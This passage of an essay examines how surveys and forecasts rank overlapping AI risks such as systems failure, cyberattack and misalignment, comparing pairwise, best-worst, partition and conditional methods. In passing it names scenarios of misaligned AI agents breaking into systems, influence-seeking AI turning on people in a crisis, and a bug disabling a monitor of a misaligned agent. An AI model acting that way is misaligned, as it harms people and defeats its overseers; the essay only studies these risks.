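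Salganik and Levy see it as an advantage that respondents can't call everything equally important, although their site offers "I can't decide". *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) objects that pairwise comparisons may be a poor choice when options can deserve the same weight, when one option can gain without another losing, and when a scale would measure the outcome more accurately. All three can be true of AI risks. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that pairwise comparisons measure qualities of texts more reliably than experts' direct ratings do, but adds that many studies of pairwise comparisons lack a proper comparison with ratings. This evidence also has little bearing on overlapping items, because texts are separate objects, like candidates in an election.

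### A wiki survey on AI risks

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) used All Our Ideas to survey 1,000 members of the American public, not experts. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants chose between pairs of statements about what matters most in making AI safe. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants added the other 44, including the five that ranked highest.

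Two of the statements were close to synonyms, but the one saying that AI should not be "used to spread misinformation" came 8th and the one saying that it should not be "used for disinformation" came 35th. The organisers had removed duplicates, but this pair remained. Some participants may have known that "disinformation" implies intent, and others may have found the word less familiar. The 27-place gap may also overstate the difference in opinion, since the scores were close together, with the top statement scoring 67 out of 100 and the fifth 63. Wording still seems to have mattered a good deal for a statement's place on the list.

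The Collective Intelligence Project sorted the statements into 15 categories and found that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. Oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores, and misuse scored highest among the categories of risk. But people may want governance because it would reduce the risks they were comparing it with. Someone who chooses "sufficient regulations" over a statement about misinformation might be thinking of regulations against misinformation. Shared incidents can't cancel out in this comparison, because a regulation is not a set of incidents. The finding is good evidence that the participants wanted AI regulated, but weaker evidence that they worried less about the risks regulation would prevent.

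### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling shows respondents four or five items and asks which is the most serious and which the least, so each question yields more information than a single pairwise comparison. Jordan Louviere developed the method and later wrote a book about it with Terry Flynn and Anthony Marley. A respondent who picks the most and least serious of four risks settles five of the six pairs among them, leaving only the order of the middle two. With five risks, she settles seven of the ten pairs.

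The simplest score for a risk is the number of times experts chose it as most serious minus the number of times they chose it as least serious, all divided by the number of times it appeared. If misalignment appears 200 times and experts choose it as most serious 90 times and least serious 30 times, it scores (90 − 30) / 200 = 0.3. With 24 risks shown in sets of four, an expert could see every risk three times in 18 questions.

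Farkas, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating awareness, fear and control associated with norovirus and other pathogens*, used best-worst choices to compare 16 everyday risks, from heart attacks to lightning. To learn how people saw norovirus, the winter vomiting bug, they surveyed 806 British adults who ate shellfish and had been in contact with rivers, lakes or the sea. Each person saw 12 sets of four risks and chose the one they feared most and the one they feared least from each set. They then did another 12 sets, choosing the risks they felt most and least able to control. Asking about each criterion separately avoids the ambiguity of a word like "serious".

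| Risk | Fear score | Control score |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Dementia | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| Terrorist attack | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Illness from bugs that antibiotics don't kill | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Norovirus | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| *Salmonella* food poisoning | 3.9 | 9.3 |
| Common cold | 0.5 | 6.9 |

The scores for all 16 risks add up to 100 in each column, so the average is 6.25. Because the total is fixed, the scores, like a ranking, can't show how afraid people are overall. For control, Farkas and colleagues recovered some of that information by also asking whether people had ever changed their behaviour to reduce each risk. They used the answers to set a zero point, above which people typically act. Norovirus scored 5.3 and dementia −24. Researchers surveying experts on AI risks could similarly ask whether each risk needs new laws now, which would show whether experts consider the lowest-ranked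 risk minor or just less urgent than the rest.

This list has overlaps too. Some strains of *Salmonella* resist antibiotics, so one case of food poisoning can belong to two items. Because best-worst questions show only a few items at a time, a designer can keep overlapping items apart. An expert who sees "cyberattack" next to job losses, biased decisions and surveillance has little reason to exclude attacks by misaligned systems. If 24 risks appear once each in six sets of four, up to six related risks can be put in different sets. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics would be difficult to place because they overlap with so many of the other risks.

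If cyberattack and misalignment never appear in the same set, experts never compare them directly, and their order depends on how each did against other risks. If both beat job losses equally often, for example, the model would give them similar scores, even if most experts would choose misalignment over cyberattack when asked. Separating the two may also fail to stop experts from treating them as distinct, because those who remember "misalignment" from an earlier set may still exclude attacks caused by misalignment when they judge "cyberattack".

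A research team could measure the effect of overlap by giving half of its experts sets that separate related risks and the other half sets that group them together. If cyberattack scored much lower alongside misalignment than its other results predicted, the team could then show both groups the two risks as a pair and ask them to count incidents that are both cyberattacks and cases of misalignment.

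## Asking for probabilities of events that do not overlap

A survey can remove overlap by asking about events that exclude each other. For example, it can ask how often an incident will involve both systems failure and misalignment, only one of them, or neither, instead of asking whether systems failure is the greater risk. Experts then don't have to guess what each label leaves out. Few lists of AI risks are suited to such questions. Slattery and colleagues observed that many are designed more for full coverage than for mutual exclusivity, while others are short because they omit risks. A partition has to be both exclusive and exhaustive, which makes it long.

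### How fast a partition grows

Three features give eight combinations, which are the seven rows in the table of a hundred incidents plus one for incidents with none of the features. Each extra feature doubles the number. The 24 risks on the MIT list give 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 combinations, and an expert who spent ten seconds on each would need more than five years without a break. A survey can probably cover four or five features at most, which give 16 or 32 combinations.

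Even a short partition needs careful wording, because several kinds of incident can happen in the same period even if each incident fits only one category. An expert might see a 60 percent chance of at least one incident in the next five years that is only a cyberattack, and a 50 percent chance of at least one that is only a systems failure. These can correctly add up to 110 percent because both could happen in those five years. To get answers that add up to 100 percent, the survey has to ask either about a single incident, such as the first to kill 50 people, or about how a large number of incidents would divide among the combinations.

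Severity levels can overlap too. On the scale used by MIT FutureTech, an incident with 50 deaths and $1 billion of physical destruction is "substantial" by its death toll and "severe" by its damage. Counting each incident only at its worst level would remove the overlap.

### Yes-or-no questions in a chain

A decision tree keeps the number of groups small by checking for one risk at a time and putting each incident under the first risk that applies. The first question might be whether an incident involves misalignment. If it does, it goes under misalignment. If not, the next question is whether it involves a cyberattack, and so on. With 24 risks, this gives only 25 groups, including one for incidents that fit none.

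The drawback is that the order of the questions determines which risk the overlap is counted under. Each of the six possible orders divides the hundred incidents differently.

| First question | Second question | Systems failure | AI-enabled cyberattack | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems failure? | Cyberattack? | 64 | 30 | 6 |
| Systems failure? | Misalignment? | 64 | 22 | 14 |
| Cyberattack? | Systems failure? | 36 | 58 | 6 |
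| Cyberattack? | Misalignment? | 20 | 58 | 22 |
| Misalignment? | Systems failure? | 34 | 22 | 44 |
| Misalignment? | Cyberattack? | 20 | 36 | 44 |

Whichever risk comes first in the tree ranks highest. The first and last rows match the earlier counts for the final-event and root-cause readings, so the designer's choice of order also determines the reading.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) presents a tree for harms from AI that affect a whole society. The tree's questions are about the people who created the technology.

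| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating it? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Willful indifference |
| Were they acting mainly for a state? | Criminal weaponization |

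Five yes answers lead to a sixth type, state weaponization. Critch and Russell borrowed this kind of question tree from safety engineers, who use it to check that they have covered every possible failure. They call their tree exhaustive, and its types also don't overlap if every question has one clear answer. They add that an exhaustive scheme isn't necessarily useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive.

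In practice the answers are not always clear. In one of their stories, software keeps governments engaged by settling small disputes while making their agreements ever more complicated. Its makers meant well, so this counts as "worse than expected". In another, a company's system learns that it gains users when they create problems for each other, and managers ignore the staff who object, so this counts as "willful indifference". The two systems go wrong in much the same way, but they are classified differently because of how much their makers knew, which an outsider may never find out.

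The tree also gives no figure for cyberattacks, which could fall under most of the types. Even the case of the criminal gang that shut down a port with AI-written malware is hard to classify. If the gang used a commercial model whose maker intended no harm, the questions about creators lead to a type other than "criminal weaponization", although criminals did the damage.

A tree with only one question can be stricter. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, use one to sort the malfunctions that might trigger a loss of control over AI into misalignment and "pure malfunctions", which they define as malfunctions that are not misalignment. Every malfunction is therefore exactly one of the two. They use the distinction to argue that solving alignment would not end the danger, because pure malfunctions might still occur.

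This keeps single malfunctions from overlapping, but not whole disasters. A software bug might switch off the monitor that would have caught a misaligned agent, and the disaster would then involve a malfunction of each kind. Stix and colleagues also sort loss of control into three degrees, with boundaries they describe as inexact. The mildest covers limited harm that is fairly easy to contain, the middle one covers great damage that is hard to contain, and the worst covers outcomes such as human extinction. An outage that did enormous damage but took engineers ten minutes to fix would not clearly fit any of them.

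### Naming a main cause

A survey can keep its overlapping labels and have respondents assign each incident to its primary cause. This adds little work, because the number of labels stays at 24. The AI Incident Database uses such a rule when it records whether reports present AI, humans or something else as the main cause of an incident. It lists 699 incidents for AI, 281 for humans and 8 for other causes.

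The word "main" can mean first, last or largest. The RAND Forecasting Initiative describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out about 80 to 90 percent of the work. Someone who took "main" to mean first would name the group, while someone who took it to mean largest would name the AI.

Definitions can also depend on facts that respondents don't have. McGregor, in slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts AI incidents into accidents, security incidents and misuse. He notes that misuse becomes a security incident if the model had guardrails that should have blocked the request. To classify a future event, an expert would have to guess what guardrails the model will have.

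Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard called AIRO, on which four AI models forecast disasters. Its main question is about global catastrophes in which AI is the "proximate cause". In law, a proximate cause is one close enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it. The phrase rules out remote contributions, but forecasters could still disagree about whether AI would be the proximate cause if terrorists released a virus that an AI system had designed.

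A loose definition can change a forecast a great deal. An automated forecast by FutureSearch gave a 59 percent chance that misalignment would do measurable systemic damage to society by 2046. FutureSearch attributes the high figure partly to the question's unusually broad definition, which includes deliberate misuse at scale. A separate forecast for misuse would count some of the same events again.

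### Tagging concrete scenarios

Respondents can instead read short scenarios and mark every label that fits, which records the overlap. In the water company's case, an expert would mark misalignment and systems failure but not cyberattack, then estimate how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. The researcher can add up the results under any reading of the labels without asking her to rank them. Each label should have its own yes-or-no question, since Pew found that forced-choice questions tend to be more accurate than checklists.

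Applying three labels to 20 scenarios takes 60 quick decisions, far fewer than a partition of 24 risks would need. But the scenarios cover only what their author thought of. If 15 of the 20 involve hacking, cyberattack will score high whatever the experts believe. Past incidents could supply the scenarios, though they would miss unprecedented disasters.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a richer set of tags. He describes six kinds of catastrophe by seven features:

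- whether anyone intended the harm
- whether the AI caused it through competence or through failure
- whether it came from humans, AI or both
- whether one agent or several were involved
- whether the causes formed a simple chain or a tangle of feedback
- whether the harm stayed with those involved or spread to others
- whether it was a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are classified as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, confined to those involved, and direct. One of these seven features has three possible values and the other six have two each, so there are 3 × 2⁶ = 192 possible profiles. Each event would fit exactly one profile if it had exactly one value for each feature.

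Chin doesn't try to keep risks from overlapping. He marks a feature "variable" when it isn't specifically relevant to a risk, so one risk can cover many profiles and two risks can share some. A single event can also fit two categories. The water company's AI succeeded at saving energy but failed to keep the pressure safe, which counts as both competence and failure. The scheme is better suited to finding safeguards, its main purpose, than to dividing up probability.

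### A questionnaire for three risks

For a list as short as systems failure, cyberattack and misalignment, a researcher can ask for the whole partition. The instructions would define the three terms and explain that labels can overlap. They would also define a serious incident, for example as a chain of events involving AI that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. The hospital agent's break-in and the outage that followed would then count as one incident.

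The expert considers the next 100 such incidents worldwide and answers these questions:

1. How many involve misalignment?
2. Of those, how many also involve an AI-enabled cyberattack?
3. Of the incidents with both, how many also involve a systems failure?
4. Of the incidents with misalignment but no cyberattack, how many involve a systems failure?
5. Of the incidents without misalignment, how many involve a cyberattack?
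6. Of those, how many also involve a systems failure?
7. Of the incidents with neither misalignment nor a cyberattack, how many involve a systems failure?
8. For each combination of two or three labels, how many incidents start with each label?
9. For each of those combinations, in how many does each label name what finally did the damage?
10. How much harm does an average incident do in each of the seven combinations?
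11. How many serious incidents do you expect in the next five years?

An expert who accepts the table of a hundred incidents answers the first seven questions with 44, 22, 14, 16, 36, 14 and 20. The remaining counts can be found by subtraction. For instance, 44 incidents involve misalignment, and 22 of those involve no cyberattack. Of those 22, 16 involve a systems failure, so 6 involve misalignment alone. These questions form a tree that continues down both branches, so their order no longer determines which category an incident falls into.

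The earlier root-cause and final-event counts depended on assumptions about which event came first or last. Questions 8 and 9 replace those assumptions with the expert's own beliefs. She might answer as follows.

| Combination | Incidents | What starts them | What finally does the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems failure and cyberattack | 14 | Cyberattack 10, systems failure 4 | Systems failure 9, cyberattack 5 |
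| Systems failure and misalignment | 16 | Misalignment 13, systems failure 3 | Systems failure 16 |
| Cyberattack and misalignment | 8 | Misalignment 5, cyberattack 3 | Cyberattack 8 |
| All three | 14 | Misalignment 9, cyberattack 4, systems failure 1 | Systems failure 10, cyberattack 4 |

The researcher can now work out all four readings. The first seven answers give the inclusive and exclusive counts. For the root-cause and final-event counts, she adds the single-label incidents to the answers from question 8 or question 9. Cyberattack, for example, starts 22 + 10 + 3 + 4 = 39 incidents.

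| Reading | Systems failure | AI-enabled cyberattack | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 64 | 58 | 44 |
| Exclusive | 20 | 22 | 6 |
| Root-cause | 28 | 39 | 33 |
| Final-event | 55 | 39 | 6 |

Misalignment no longer ranks highest when the risks are compared by root cause, because this expert thinks that attacks and failures sometimes happen first. A funder interested in origins and an emergency planner interested in outcomes can both use these answers.

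Question 10 turns counts into expected harm. Precise figures would be guesswork for disasters without precedent, so the researcher could offer broad bands, each ten times as large as the one before. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends such bands for likelihood and severity when past data are scarce. Question 11 records how alarmed the expert is overall, which rankings and pairwise comparisons leave out.

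The questionnaire asks for 25 numbers about three risks, and adding a fourth risk would raise that to 65. A researcher with a longer list could limit the questionnaire to the few risks whose overlap matters most, such as dangerous capabilities and weapons.

### Nested questions in practice

Nested questions ask about an event and then about a special case of it, which takes far fewer answers than a partition. Conditional questions, a related method, start from an assumption. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* asked whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. The median of 368 forecasters was 35 percent at one point. The next question, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), asked whether an AI catastrophe would cut the human population by at least 95 percent, and the forecast at one point was 45 percent. Multiplying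 the two gives about a 16 percent chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be an AI catastrophe of that severity. An error in either forecast carries through to the result.

The largest recent example comes from LEAP, the expert panel whose question about vote shares led to the earlier dispute. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its ninth wave asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10 percent chance of an AI-related one. Assuming slow progress, the median for an AI-related catastrophe was 2 percent.

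Even for a single expert who gave both answers, subtracting 10 from 15 gives only the chance of a century with a catastrophe but no AI-related one. The chance of a catastrophe from other causes could exceed 5 percent, because a century could contain both an AI disaster and a natural pandemic.

Dividing one median by another can also mislead, because the two medians may come from different people. If three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1, 10 and 20 percent and that of any catastrophe at 15, 12 and 40 percent, the medians are again 10 and 15 percent. The AI shares of the three experts' totals are 7, 83 and 50 percent, so the median share is 50 percent, not the 67 percent that comes from dividing 10 by 15. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by calculating each respondent's share first. The median expert attributed about 67 percent of the risk to AI if AI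 progress is rapid and roughly 30 percent if it is slow.

Some forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. The disagreement may be partly about the future and partly about what "AI-related" means. If a virus escapes from a laboratory that used AI to plan its experiments, AI played a part in the resulting catastrophe without necessarily causing it. The institute's post also describes the question as covering catastrophes "directly caused by AI", which is narrower than "AI-related". Even when one category is nested inside another, people still have to agree on what the inner category includes.

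The same wave included a question about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62 percent and the median member of the public at 35 percent. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, put it at 70 percent. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or deliberate human weaponization of AI.

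These pathways overlap. Most cyberattacks to date have been deliberate human acts, so anyone who expects AI-enabled attacks by people should also expect weaponization. Weaponization came lower than cyberattacks, which suggests that forecasters didn't count cyberattacks as weaponization, or expected many of the attacks to come from AI systems acting on their own. The institute's post doesn't say whether forecasters chose from a list or described the events in their own words. The order of the pathways is therefore much harder to interpret than the 62 percent.

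### The 2021 survey of existential risk scenarios

An earlier survey tried to divide a whole catastrophe among its possible causes. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then gave probabilities to five scenarios and to "other". *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the results, describes the five:

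- AI quickly becomes far more intelligent than people and acts on untested goals.
- AI systems that seek influence behave well until a crisis, then turn on people.
- AI systems pursue measurable targets, such as reported crime, at the expense of what people really want.
- AI leads to a war between countries.
- People deliberately use AI to do great harm.

The medians for these scenarios were between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. Individual answers varied widely. Every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one respondent, and 77 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 percent or less.

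Conditional probabilities and an "other" option make the list exhaustive, but its scenarios can still overlap. For example, an AI system that controls nuclear weapons might seek influence and start a war between countries. A terrorist might release a system that then becomes superintelligent. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged limitations in the survey, "especially with regards to the mutual exclusivity of different scenarios", and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

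The definition of the catastrophe was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented, had anyone built it. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. AIRO's "proximate cause" would probably exclude that war, so the two forecasts cover different sets of disasters.

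An overlapping group of scenarios needs its own calculation, because the scenarios' medians can't simply be added together. The first three scenarios all involve AI systems with the wrong aims, and their medians add up to at most 37.5 percent. But when Clarke and colleagues added each respondent's three answers before taking the median, the result was 50 percent.

### Probabilities also depend on how a list is divided

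The main objection to partitions is that people's probabilities depend on which categories are listed, even when the categories don't overlap. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. The full version had six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a branch for all other problems. People estimated how often each would be the cause, and gave the last branch 7.8 percent on average.

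Another group saw the tree with the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism removed. The first group had given those three causes 39 percent, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47 percent. It rose only to 14 percent, and people assigned most of the difference to the causes still shown. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for the missing causes. In a further test, people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

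Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

The formula resembles Luce's rule, but it allows the support for an event to grow when the description lists the event's parts. In one study, 120 Stanford students estimated the shares of deaths in the United States due to different causes. They attributed 58 percent to natural causes. When the question divided natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the three estimates added up to 73 percent.

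Greater detail can make an estimate more accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so the estimate of 73 percent was closer to the truth, because the list had reminded people of things they had overlooked. With AI risks, however, nobody can check which version is closer. "Attacks on power grids, hospitals, banks and other targets" will probably get a higher total than "cyberattacks", and the researcher won't know whether it should.

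Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found another cause in 2005. They argued that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little towards what they believe. In five studies, people's judgements leaned towards an equal split across whatever options they were shown. The effect was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

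A simple formula shows how this could affect a survey. Let *p* be what an expert believes, *n* the number of options and *w* the weight she gives to equal shares:

answer = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × *p*

Suppose an expert believes that the first AI catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of starting with misalignment and a 50 percent chance of starting with a cyberattack, but her answers are a weighted average of her beliefs and an equal split among the options, with a weight of one third on the equal split. On a list of three causes, she answers 24 percent for misalignment and 44 percent for cyberattack. If the designer divides cyberattack into five types, making seven options, her answer for misalignment falls to 18 percent and her answers for the five types add up to 57 percent. Dividing a category increases its total probability here, whereas vote splitting reduces the number of first choices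 it receives.

The 2021 survey may show the same drift. With six options, an equal share is about 17 percent, and the average answers for the five named scenarios were between 15 and 18 percent. But strong disagreement could produce similar averages, because one person's 70 percent offsets another's 5. Clarke and colleagues calculated that if respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option, answers would have differed from the centre by about 28 points on average. The actual average difference was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the option. Responses therefore fell between equal shares and complete certainty in one scenario, but these figures don't show how much the length of the list affected them.

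The model questionnaire has the same bias, but spreads its effect fairly evenly. A respondent who answered "half" to each of the first seven questions would put 12.5 incidents in each of the eight combinations, and all three risks would tie at 50 on the inclusive reading. In a chain of questions that stops at the first yes, answering "half" each time would assign 50 incidents to the first risk and 25 to the second.

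### Using several partitions and checking for contradictions

A researcher can measure the effect of how a list is divided by giving half of the experts the list of three causes and the other half the list of seven. If everyone leaned towards equal shares as in the formula, the average answers for misalignment would be 24.4 and 18.1 percent. The difference of 6.3 points equals *w* × (1/3 − 1/7), so *w* is one third, and working backwards from either answer gives the original belief of 20 percent. Real experts will lean by different amounts, so the correction is only approximate, but a large gap between the two groups would still be a sign that the answers depend on the list. AI Impacts asks about several topics in more than one way because earlier surveys showed that wording affects the answers.

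Surveys can also check answers by asking for the probability of a whole as well as its parts. If an expert gives cyberattacks 40 percent and then gives their five types a total of 60, the survey can show her both figures and ask which she wants to change. The check is even simpler with nested questions, since an AI catastrophe can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. AIRO's forecasts of 6 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 8.5 percent for any catastrophe are consistent with this, as are LEAP's unconditional medians of 2 and 4.2 percent. Consistent answers can still be wrong, though, and one model on the dashboard gave the AI catastrophe 1.5 percent while another gave it 7.5.

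These checks make surveys longer, and experts get tired. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that AI models can forecast many outcomes without getting tired, and reports that one matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. A team could have models work through dozens of partitions, find the ones that change the answers most, and ask experts only about those. The models' answers might also lean towards equal shares, but the same comparison between short and long lists would reveal it.
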